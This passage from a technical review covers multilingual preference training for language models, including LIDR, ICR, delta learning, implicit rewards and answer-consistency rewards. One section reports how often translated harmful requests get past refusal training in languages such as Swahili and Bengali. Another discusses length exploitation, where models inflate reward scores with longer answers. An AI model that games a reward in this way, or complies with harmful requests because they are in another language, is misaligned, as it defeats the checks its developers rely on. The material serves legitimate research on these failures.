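| Seed model | 35.12 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 2.79 |
| Two rounds, self-translation | 39.27 | 4.49 | 2.07 | 28.07 |
| Two rounds, Google Translate | 38.38 | 5.99 | 3.45 | 29.10 |

Thai improved greatly, mostly in the first round, when it reached 23.27%. Such a fast jump looks more like the model starting to answer in Thai than learning to give better advice. Bengali and Swahili remained very weak. Google Translate helped them a little, but it added knowledge of both languages from outside the model, so this is no longer pure self-improvement. A model that can barely write Swahili needs more Swahili text before preference training.

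### How English can improve on its own answers

In the Russian pairs, the chosen response is usually better than what the model would have written in Russian, so it isn't surprising that imitating it helps. But the chosen response in an English pair is one the model already gives.

Training on such responses does very little by itself. Write ∇ log π(y|x) for the change to the model's parameters that would raise the log-probability of response y fastest. If the model samples its responses from its own distribution, the average of these changes is

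Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes towards individual responses cancel out on average.

DPO combines a push towards the chosen response with an equal push away from the rejected one. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so in English the pushes towards the chosen responses cancel out, leaving only the pushes away from the rejected ones. The model improves if the rejected responses contain faults that it also makes in English, though less often. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' explanation that English benefits from the translated responses as examples of what to avoid.

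### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea without translation. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

A toy experiment shows how this works. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. The average was 4.4 after supervised training on responses with three headings, and 81.1 after DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two. The model had learned to write more headings, and it wrote far more than either response in a pair contained. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

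DPO can exaggerate any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. If English answers are longer than translated ones, or sound less translated, it can amplify those differences as readily as it improves the content.

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment with pairs that closely resemble LIDR's English pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average instead fell to 62.7 with supervised training on the model's own answers, and to 63.2 with the pairs reversed. So a model can improve when the chosen responses are its own, and here the order of the pair mattered.

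But the effect was small. With 50,000 pairs, their model's score on the English AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 24.9 to 25.7. In LIDR's first round, Llama 3's score rose from 24.9 to 30.1 with only 1,000 English pairs. The comparison is rough because the two papers score the benchmark differently, but delta learning better explains why LIDR's English score rose than why it rose so much. Longer answers account for some of the remaining gain, and the 4,000 pairs in other languages may have helped. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with reversed pairs or with English pairs alone, either of which would help to separate these causes.

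### When a weaker example points the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a classifier that sorts points into two groups. Such a classifier amounts to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let α₀ be the cosine of this angle for the student, and α_c and α_r the cosines for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. A cosine of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Under some technical conditions, training helps if

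(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · N

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's existing mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated teachers make mistakes almost perpendicular to the student's. N is then close to zero, and any lead of the chosen teacher over the rejected one helps.

The English pairs in LIDR don't fit this case, because the student is also the chosen teacher. Putting the student in that role simplifies the condition to

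α₀ · s > α_r

where s is the cosine of the angle between the student and the rejected teacher. Suppose α₀ is 0.8 and α_r is 0.6, so that s must be above 0.75. If the rejected teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's, s is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and training makes the student worse. If the rejected teacher makes the same mistakes but larger ones, s can reach 0.96 and the student improves.

A language model is more complicated than this classifier, but the condition suggests why a model's own answers in another language could make good rejected responses. Many of its mistakes in German and English probably have the same source, such as a fact it has learned wrongly. Training it away from an unrelated model's errors would be less useful.

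### How well the hypothesis has held up

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on reasoning and found evidence for it. Nemotron-8B learned about as much maths when trained to prefer a weak model's working to an even weaker model's as when trained on a much stronger model's answers, sorted into correct and incorrect.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues built pairs using all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected answers. Nemotron scored 71.1% on maths before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the combination. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The results could also mean that some of the gain comes from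 preference training in general, however the pairs are labelled. Either explanation could apply to LIDR's maths pairs, where both answers are often correct.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that making rejected responses worse adds little once the contrast is large enough. If so, English should gain less from LIDR than the other languages, because its chosen responses are no better than before. The MT-Bench scores fit that prediction, but the win rates contradict it.

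Translation may also make the pairs less effective. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained two models, of 3 and 9 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that each model had written directly in the language of the prompt. A separate reward model, trained on English preferences, ranked the responses. The benefit shrank when the responses came from another model. LIDR's translations come from the model being trained, but they aren't what it would normally write in reply to the prompt, so they may lose some of this advantage.

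### Why the signal fades

LIDR training shrinks the quality gap it learns from. The first round makes the model's responses to Russian prompts more like its translated English responses, so in the second round the chosen and rejected Russian responses are closer in quality and the preference labels are less often correct.

Yang and colleagues measured reward accuracy again at the start of each round. After the first round, accuracy fell from 0.74 in Russian and 0.70 in German towards the range of Spanish and French, where it stayed low with some fluctuation. Accuracy in English did not decline in the same way. In Italian, which they had left out of training, accuracy rose as the model's English improved.

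If the two Russian responses become equally good and similar in style, the label is no better than chance. The pushes towards chosen responses and away from rejected ones then cancel out on average, leaving only noise and the supervised term. Losses in translation can lower label accuracy below 0.5, and further training would then make the model's Russian worse.

Accuracy can stay high even then in English, where the rejected response is the translation, so high accuracy is weak evidence that there is still something useful to learn.

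A large gap doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Geng and colleagues trained a model on 21 datasets, each pairing responses from two Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the benefit grew with the gap in grades only up to about 0.55 points. One reason, according to *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), is that DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already separates easily. Two of the datasets made the model worse, even though their chosen responses were better than their rejected ones. Both the chosen and the rejected responses came from models far stronger than the one in training, and DPO made good responses of both kinds less likely. LIDR's supervised term guards against that drop in likelihood.

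Whether LIDR closes the language gap depends on the measure. On MT-Bench, Llama 3's lead in English over the other four training languages shrank from 1.47 points to 0.67. In win rates, the English lead grew from 12.7 points to 14.9 for Llama 3 and from 10.5 to 16.2 for Qwen2. Win rates compare each response with GPT-4 Turbo's response in the same language, so they don't measure the gap directly, but they don't show that it closed either.

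To decide when to stop, a developer can repeat the reward-accuracy check before each round and leave out any language that no longer passes. Russian might need two rounds, while Spanish needs one or none.

### What happened when researchers ran LIDR again

Yang and colleagues reran LIDR, their earlier method, as a comparison for their newer one, ICR. They started from a version of Llama 3 that others had trained on English preferences, and used 3,000 prompts per language. The average win rate rose from 13.71% to 17.00% at best, less than half the gain in the original experiment, and the second round made results worse in most languages. The starting model's English lead was only 4.6 points, compared with 12.7 for the original one, so the gap to learn from was smaller.

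Guo and colleagues worked independently of that team in their runs on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, two of which got worse. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) were also independent of the team. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, they used the official LIDR code to train three sizes of Qwen2.5. Average accuracy on MGSM in 11 languages rose from 33.1% to 39.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.2% to 54.6% for the 7-billion and from 55.2% to 65.7% for the 14-billion. Accuracy in English rose for all three, by 1.0 to 5.2 points.

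Some of these gains may come from fixing how the models answered rather than from better reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.2% of the Spanish problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48.8%. The larger model is very unlikely to be worse at Spanish or arithmetic, so something else, such as the format of its answers, probably lowered its score.

The same doubt applies to the original Llama result. Elhady and colleagues report an average of 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without LIDR training, in the five languages LIDR trained on. Yang and colleagues had measured 51.5% before training and 63.2% after it. LIDR's gain of 11.6 points would shrink to 0.7 against the higher starting point. The tests may have used different prompts or slightly different releases of the model, and Elhady and colleagues seem to have copied LIDR's Llama scores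 from the original paper rather than retraining the model. But a developer should try better prompts on the seed model before crediting an improvement to training.

Elhady and colleagues also tested the Qwen models on harder material. MMATH and PolyMath are maths benchmarks, and mGPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model size | mGPQA, before → after | MMATH, before → after | PolyMath, before → after |
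|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 22.8 → 18.8 | 46.9 → 45.0 | 7.5 → 5.9 |
| 7 billion | 24.6 → 23.5 | 71.1 → 67.0 | 18.0 → 16.2 |
| 14 billion | 28.2 → 29.4 | 72.2 → 70.5 | 17.5 → 15.2 |

Eight of the nine scores fell. Elhady and colleagues' own method, which rewards matching answers across languages, also used grade-school problems but raised all nine scores, so easy training problems alone don't explain the drop. LIDR may teach a model to copy the form of its short English solutions, which works for grade-school problems but not for ones that need longer reasoning.

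## Scoring responses with preferences the model learned in English

LIDR's labels become less accurate as the gap between the languages closes. ICR, the later method from the same team, scores responses one at a time and compares each only with others in the same language, so in principle it could keep working on a model whose Russian is as good as its English.

ICR requires a model that has already learned preferences in English. Yang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, which another group had made by fine-tuning Meta's base model on conversations and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons. An AI model judged those comparisons, so the preferences that ICR transfers to Russian come from a model rather than from people.

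### From ten responses to one pair

Yang and colleagues took 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and translated them into Spanish, Russian, German and French with Google Translate. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The model answers every prompt ten times in each language, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. A script attaches each response to the English version of its prompt. If the response should be in Spanish, the script also adds an instruction, in English, to answer only in Spanish.
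3. Two models compute how likely the response is after this English prompt. One is the current model, and the other is the fine-tuned model from before any preference training. Their log-probabilities give the implicit reward, and the script subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The highest-scoring of the ten responses becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Both go back to the Spanish prompt.
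5. The model trains on these pairs with the same loss as LIDR, and the result starts the next round.

Write x′ for the English prompt with its added instruction, π for the current model and π_I for the model from before preference training. The score is

score(y) = β log[π(y|x′)/π_I(y|x′)] − α|y|

where |y| is the length of the response and α sets the size of the penalty. The first term is the implicit reward from the first section.

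Suppose a user asks in Spanish how to remove a wine stain, and we score three of the ten responses. The log-probabilities are invented, and we set β to 0.1 and α to 0.005 per word piece.

| Response | Length | log π_I | log π | Implicit reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps | 120 | −180 | −160 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| One vague tip | 60 | −70 | −66 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
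| The same steps, padded | 300 | −420 | −395 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The clear steps become the chosen response and the vague tip the rejected one, although the model is far more likely to write the vague tip. Without the penalty, the padded response would have ranked first.

For 3,000 prompts in each of five languages, the model writes 150,000 responses per round. Two models score each response, for a total of 300,000 scoring passes. Scoring takes much less compute than writing because a model can process all of a finished text at once. This produces 15,000 preference pairs, or about 940 updates in batches of 16. LIDR would require 30,000 texts for the same prompts, including translations, so ICR needs about five times as much writing to produce its labels.

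Fewer prompts may be enough. After one round of training with 1,000 prompts, the average length-controlled win rate was 15.9%, compared with 16.5% for 3,000 and 17.7% for 5,000.

### Which prompt to score against

Yang and colleagues scored Spanish responses against English prompts, even when Spanish prompts were available, to keep the scoring close to how the model learned its preferences, which was from responses to English prompts. They tested two alternatives. One scores the response against the Spanish prompt, and the other has the model translate the response into English and scores the translation. They also tried a separate reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, which include votes in many languages.

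GPT-4o judged 100 pairs per language. The table also gives the length-controlled win rate in the four non-English languages after one round of training on each implicit reward. This win rate was 11.0% before training.

| Scoring method | Accuracy, all five languages | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other four | Win rate, other four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt (ICR) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 15.5 |
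| Prompt in the response's language | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| Response translated into English | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 7.3 |
| Separate reward model | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | not trained |

The overall averages make the weaker methods look better than they are, because the three implicit rewards are identical in English. Outside English, the English prompt leads the native one by 0.09, about two and a half standard errors with 400 pairs each. Its lead over the separate reward model is less than one standard error, so neither is clearly better.

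The win rates follow the same order. With native prompts, the gain ranged from 4.1 points in French to zero in German, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this reward depends on how well the model already handles the language. English scores also differed, although the English pairs were the same in all three runs. The length-controlled win rate in English was 20.5% with ICR's reward and 18.4% with translated scoring, so bad labels in Spanish or German seem to lower performance in English.

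The English prompt may also lead because it includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, which the Spanish prompt lacks. GPT-4o's first rule for a good answer was again that it should be in the right language, so the instruction may help the reward give lower scores to responses in the wrong language. Adding it to the Spanish prompts would show how much of the lead it explains, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

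### Why translation fails here when LIDR relies on it

LIDR never scores a translation, because its labels depend only on where a response came from. In the earlier test of Llama 3, the translated Russian responses were also so much better than the direct ones that a translation could lose considerable quality and still be correctly labelled as the better response.

ICR has to rank ten responses that the same model wrote to the same prompt in the same language, and most of them are about equally good. Suppose two responses differ in quality by d, and translation adds an independent random error with standard deviation s to the score of each. The better one comes out ahead with probability

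Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, a difference of 2 gives the right order 92% of the time, and a difference of 0.2 gives it only 56% of the time. Taking the best and worst of ten doesn't help much, because the extreme scores then tend to belong to the responses with the largest errors.

Random error can't push expected accuracy below one half, but the measured accuracy is 0.47. The shortfall may be due to chance or to the judge's option of declaring a tie. But translation also erases faults that the judge marks down, such as bad Spanish grammar or an English answer to a Spanish request.

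Implicit rewards may be particularly prone to error on translated wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which add an output layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of a response. In one experiment, they trained both kinds to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both ranked the original phrases perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only 2% of the time.

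This is because an implicit reward is a change in probability. Training that makes one wording more likely takes probability away from other wordings with the same meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can end up with a lower reward than before. Wordings don't compete in this way under an explicit reward model, which can score two sentences alike if its internal representations of them are similar.

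Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The middle row is close to what ICR does, because it includes French and Spanish responses scored with preferences from UltraFeedback. The implicit reward was right about 60% of the time on that row, a little below the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured. The explicit reward was better, so a developer who already has the English comparisons should consider training a separate reward model on them. The implicit reward did better on maths and code, however.

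### What two rounds did

These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, before training and after two rounds:

| Language | Length-controlled, before (%) | Length-controlled, after (%) | Raw, before (%) | Raw, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.24 | 21.19 | 17.35 | 31.38 |
| Spanish | 11.32 | 16.88 | 12.41 | 23.37 |
| Russian | 11.05 | 18.11 | 13.82 | 25.76 |
| German | 10.17 | 17.92 | 11.87 | 26.27 |
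| French | 11.56 | 17.12 | 13.09 | 25.35 |
| Average | 12.27 | 18.24 | 13.71 | 26.43 |

The raw average rose by 12.7 points and the length-controlled average by 6.0, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Every language improved on the length-controlled measure, with English gaining least. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which raised the length-controlled average to 16.5%. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4o graded out of 10, the average rose from 6.20 to 6.77. Scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed.

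A separate run used English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Thai's length-corrected score rose from 10.3% to 23.2% and Bengali's from 3.0% to 7.9%. Swahili's rose only from 2.6% to 3.2%, since choosing among ten responses helps little when all ten are bad.

ICR also works with KTO, an alternative to DPO that learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs. ICR raised the length-controlled average from 12.1% to 15.3% for a version of Llama that others had already trained with KTO on English. The English score barely changed (15.0% to 15.2%).

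The most useful comparison with LIDR is on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model LIDR was designed around. After two rounds, ICR's raw win rate averaged 27.24%, compared with 22.18% for LIDR. In English the two were nearly level, with ICR at 35.3% and LIDR at 34.1%. In the other four languages ICR averaged 25.2% and LIDR 19.2%. The length-controlled averages were 22.0% for ICR and 16.8% for LIDR, so longer answers don't explain ICR's lead.

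Some of that lead may come from the extra sampling, since ten attempts give a method more to choose from than one, whatever reward it uses. It is also unclear which reference model Yang and colleagues used to score responses here, because Meta has not released the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from before its preference training. Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a great deal of preference data, so ICR had richer preferences to draw on than those in UltraFeedback alone. LIDR also started from this model, but its labels did not use what the model had learned about preferences.

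### Keeping length and drift out of the reward

The implicit reward is a sum over every word piece in a response, so a longer response can score higher without being any better. If preference training raised the log-probability of each piece by 0.05, then with β = 0.1 a response of 100 pieces would score 0.5 and one of 400 would score 2.0. A model trained on such labels writes longer answers, which score higher still in the next round, a problem researchers call length exploitation.

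ICR uses a penalty to keep the model from learning much from response length alone. For each language, Yang and colleagues choose the α that brings the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses as close together as possible.

The other control is the fixed reference model. Let π₀ be the English-trained starting model and π₁ the model after one round. The implicit reward that scores responses in the second round can then be split into two parts:

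β log[π₁/π_I] = β log[π₁/π₀] + β log[π₀/π_I]

The last term holds the preferences learned from UltraFeedback. The one before it holds what the model learned in the first round from its own labels. If the reference model moved forward with training, from π_I to π₀, the UltraFeedback term would vanish and the model would be scoring responses only by its own latest habits. Keeping π_I in place retains both. (This applies only to scoring. The DPO loss still uses the model from the start of each round as its reference.)

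Yang and colleagues removed each control in turn:

| Round and setting | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.27 | 13.71 | 1,695 |
| Round 1, no length penalty | 14.25 | 23.07 | 2,474 |
| Round 1, with penalty | 16.52 | 21.86 | 2,024 |
| Round 2, moving reference | 16.74 | 26.62 | 2,371 |
| Round 2, fixed reference | 18.24 | 26.43 | 2,255 |

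Dropping either control raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate, so a developer who looked only at raw win rates would have removed both controls.

The controls slow length exploitation but don't stop it. Even with both in place, responses grew by a third over two rounds. In the run with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, the second round raised the raw English win rate from 24.5% to 32.1%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 22.0% to 17.7%, almost back to where it had started.

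### Other evidence that English rewards transfer

ICR depends on English preferences being useful in other languages, and researchers had already found signs of this with separate reward models. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a model's summaries or conversation in another. People preferred the improved model's responses to the original's in up to about 70% of comparisons. English was usually among the best languages to train the reward model in. Across 30 language pairs, transferring a reward model directly gave an average win rate of 58.8%, slightly better than the 57.5% from translating its training data first.

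Sometimes a reward model trained in another language even beat one trained in the language of the responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because every reward model overvalues certain words. A model writing Spanish can learn to raise its score with words that a Spanish reward model overvalues, but it seldom writes the words that an English one overvalues. Their direct evidence is weak, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language, compared with 63% when the languages differed.

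In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 3 billion parameters on 86,000 English comparisons, and others on machine translations of the same comparisons. They tested both on picking the better of two responses in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English-trained models were more accurate on average in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Training on English also changed the base model's internal representations least, and Hong and colleagues think this is why the English-trained models kept more of the base model's knowledge of other languages.

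On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, English training lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 54.7% for the Llama reward model and from 69.8% to 58.7% for the Qwen one. These drops don't show in the averages because large gains on reasoning, which in this test includes a lot of code, offset them. The comparison also doesn't cover preference data that Chinese speakers write themselves, because the Chinese training data was a machine translation.

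Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to label responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for DPO. Labels from the English-trained reward model raised win rates by up to 9.3 points (in Spanish) and did at least as well as labels from the reward models trained in each language.

Recent work by Zhang and colleagues supports this with newer models. They also used a reward model trained on English preferences. It was built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B and picked the better response 88.2% of the time across 23 languages. In each language, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the best as the chosen response. The rejected response was one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, whereas ICR would use the worst. The trained 9-billion-parameter model beat its original version in all seven main languages, with length-controlled win rates of 53.8% to 58.4%. A second judge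 also favoured the trained model, but by smaller margins. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the second judge preferred the original in English and Danish.

Both methods compare responses within a single language, which helps if a reward model scores Swahili responses higher than equivalent English ones. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examined this kind of bias in eight judges and reward models, using matching texts in 22 languages. If the bias adds the same amount to every Swahili response, it cancels out when both responses in a pair are in Swahili, but not when the pair mixes languages.

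Training a reward model in more languages may work better than training it only in English. *mR3* reports that models acting as judges do worse outside English, and that its reward models, trained on 72 languages, outperformed a judge up to nine times their size. If a language has decent preference data, that data is still worth trying.

### Carrying refusals from English to other languages

Safety training has the same imbalance as other preference training. A model that refuses to help with a crime in English may comply in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to give the other languages the strength of preference that the model already has in English. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), starts from a harmful request with a safe response y_w, usually a refusal, and an unsafe one y_l. It measures how strongly the model prefers the safe response:

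gap = log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|

The gap is the difference in average log-probability per word piece between the refusal and the unsafe response, and calculating it requires no reference model. In English, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.58, so a typical piece of the refusal was nearly five times as likely as a typical piece of the unsafe response. In Bengali, the gap was 0.04, so typical pieces of the two responses were about equally likely.

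Training then minimises

(β · gap in the target language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

The English gap comes from the frozen original model, so it is a fixed target for each request. With β = 1, an English gap of 1.5 and a Swahili gap of 0.1, the first term is 1.96. It falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.5, and training would reduce a larger gap. DPO has no such stopping point. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English prompt and h_ref is the original model's, so this term limits changes to the model's English behaviour.

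Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 requests. For each, they took an unsafe response from an existing English safety dataset and had the model write its own refusal. They then used Google Translate to translate everything into six other languages. They tested the result on 315 harmful requests translated by people, and counted an attack as successful unless the model gave a meaningful refusal.

| Language | Gap before training | Successful attacks, before (%) | Successful attacks, after (%) |
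|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 52.4 | 4.8 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5 | 12.4 |

The average fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. DPO on the same data reached 14.7%, and the best of the other methods reached 11.5%. Gemma-2-9B started safer and improved from 11.0% to 6.8%. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 37.6% to 30.3%. In Swahili, 92% of attacks on it still counted as successful, but that includes the irrelevant answers it often gives in that language.

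Llama kept its general ability. Its scores on conversation and general knowledge rose or fell by about 1% or 2%, and its maths improved in Swahili. None of these tests specifically measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the obvious risk of training it to refuse more.

Length also matters here because unsafe responses tend to be longer than refusals. When Zhao and colleagues stopped dividing the score by length, the share of attacks that succeeded rose to 45.1%, higher than before training.

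It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from English. Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with 1.58 for every request. They describe the gains as limited, but successful attacks fell to 5.1%, slightly lower than with MPO, and conversation scores were only a little worse (5.17 against 5.25 out of 10). A target of 0.1 made the model much less safe, and a target of 2.0 cut successful attacks to 2.1% but made its conversation worse. So the English gap seems useful mainly for setting a sensible target, and varying the target by request adds little to safety.

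Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap with DPO's implicit reward. They didn't have the versions of these models from just before preference training, so they used the base models as references. For Llama, the gap was larger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), although the model was much less safe in Bengali. Differences in length probably contributed, but an implicit reward is hard to trust without the right reference model. Anyone who runs ICR on a released model could have the same problem. Yang and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments by choosing a model whose earlier version was public.

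## Rewarding answers that match across languages

LIDR and ICR rank whole responses. Maths problems allow a simpler reward, because the correct answer is the same number in every language and a short script can check whether two answers match. A developer can then reward a model for giving the same answer in Swahili as in English, without needing an answer key.

### MAPO and matching the working

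*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the earliest method of this kind, compared the reasoning in solutions instead of the final answers. It had a model solve each problem in English and several times in each of nine other languages. For a Swahili solution Y, for example, a separate translation model computed P(Ȳ | Y), the probability of producing the English solution Ȳ as its translation. A Swahili solution that follows the same steps as the English one gets a high score. *MAPO* ranked the solutions in each language by this score and used DPO to train the model on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked solutions, over three rounds.

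In one problem, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more students than that want bacon. The model added the two numbers in English (348) but subtracted them in Chinese (16). After training, it added them in Chinese too.

On MSVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems in ten languages, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 57.4% for the weakest 7-billion-parameter model and from 59.0% to 74.6% for the strongest. Accuracy in English rose by about 7 to 12 points, although the training pairs contained no English. On MGSM, the same weakest model gained 2.1 points and the strongest gained 9.3.

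She and her colleagues also fine-tuned the models on sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. Although this method used an answer key, the weakest model gained only 7.5 points on MSVAMP and lost 5.1 on MGSM. Some of MAPO's lead may come from DPO, which trains the model on bad solutions as well as good ones.

MAPO failed when the researchers reused problems from the model's earlier fine-tuning. After one round, the weakest model scored 31.6% on MSVAMP, well below its starting score. It had memorised those problems, so its samples were too alike to rank usefully. Rewards based on matching final answers also need samples that differ.

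MAPO relies on labels, because its models were already trained on worked solutions that others had translated into all nine languages. The translation model also adds outside knowledge. And since the score measures resemblance to the English solution, a correct Swahili solution that uses a different method can score lower than one that repeats a mistake from the English.

### Matching only the final answer

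Elhady and colleagues dropped both the translation model and the comparison of working. Their training data consists of 1,000 English questions from GSM8K, without the answers, and training has five steps:

1. The model translates each question into the other training languages.
2. It answers every version 32 times.
3. A script extracts the final number from each response.
4. Each response earns a reward that depends on how common its answer is in a chosen set of answers, called the target.
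5. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that LRPO builds on, makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

One pass through 1,000 questions in ten languages takes 320,000 responses, about twice as many as ICR writes in a round.

Write p_ℓ(y) for the share of answers in language ℓ that equal y. A response with answer y earns

reward = log q(y)

where q is the target. The reward is zero if every answer in the target is y, and it falls as y becomes rarer. Elhady and colleagues tried three targets:

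- **Own language:** q = p_ℓ, so Swahili answers are compared only with other Swahili answers.
- **English:** q = max(p_en, 0.01). The floor of 0.01 keeps the reward finite for answers that never occur in English.
- **All languages:** q is the average of p over every language, including the one being scored.

The average reward in a language is

Σ p_ℓ(y) log q(y) = −H(p_ℓ) − KL(p_ℓ ‖ q)

H is the entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. The KL term measures how far the model's answers in a language are from the target. So the reward favours answers that agree with each other and with the target. When the target is the language's own answer distribution, the KL term is zero and the reward depends only on agreement within that language.

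However, training on this reward can turn a narrow lead in the target into near-certainty in Swahili, rather than teaching the model to copy the target's uncertainty. Suppose 40% of the English answers are 12, 35% are 15 and the rest are scattered. A model that always answers 12 in Swahili gets a higher average reward than one that reproduces the English mix.

The method needs final answers that a script can compare, a requirement that two other consistency methods, PCO and DCO, avoid.

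### One problem, three targets

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model answers four times in each of three languages:

| Language | Answers |
|---|---|
| English | 12, 12, 12, 15 |
| German | 12, 12, 15, 15 |
| Swahili | 15, 12, 9, 9 |

These are the rewards for the three different Swahili answers:

| Swahili answer | Own-language target | English target | All-languages target |
|---|---|---|---|
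| 12 (correct) | log 0.25 = −1.39 | log 0.75 = −0.29 | log 0.50 = −0.69 |
| 15 | log 0.25 = −1.39 | log 0.25 = −1.39 | log 0.33 = −1.10 |
| 9 | log 0.50 = −0.69 | log 0.01 = −4.61 | log 0.17 = −1.79 |

The own-language target favours the wrong answer, 9, because it is the most common answer in Swahili. Combining the languages makes 12 the best answer, with six of the twelve votes. The English target favours 12 more strongly, because none of the English answers is 9, so 9 gets the minimum reward.

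Much of that extra strength disappears when standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correct answer, 12, then scores −1.0 with the own-language target, +1.3 with the English one and +1.4 with all languages combined. The wrong answer 15 also scores above average with both cross-language targets, so training makes it more likely too, though less so than 12.

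If all four Swahili answers had been 9, they would have earned equal rewards, and the model would have learned nothing from the Swahili version, whatever the target was. The method can make a correct answer more common only if the model already gives it sometimes.

### Results on Qwen2.5

These are the percentages of correct MGSM answers before and after training with the all-languages target. The average covers 11 languages, including English.

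| Model size | Average | English | Russian | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.1 → 40.9 | 52.4 → 50.3 | 46.5 → 55.2 | 12.0 → 21.2 | 2.8 → 5.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.2 → 59.3 | 78.6 → 81.8 | 37.4 → 76.0 | 30.0 → 54.8 | 19.8 → 17.6 |
| 14 billion | 55.2 → 76.9 | 84.2 → 88.4 | 44.0 → 88.4 | 37.6 → 65.6 | 40.4 → 49.6 |

The average gains were 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points, larger than LIDR's at every size in the same study. On the three harder benchmarks where LIDR mostly lowered scores, this method raised them by 0.6 to 6.2 points.

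As with LIDR, better reasoning probably doesn't explain all of these gains. Training doubled the 14-billion-parameter model's Russian score, but when Elhady and colleagues asked the untrained model to reason in English, it scored 73.6% in Russian and 65.2% on average. Changing the prompt therefore achieves nearly half of the 21.7-point gain.

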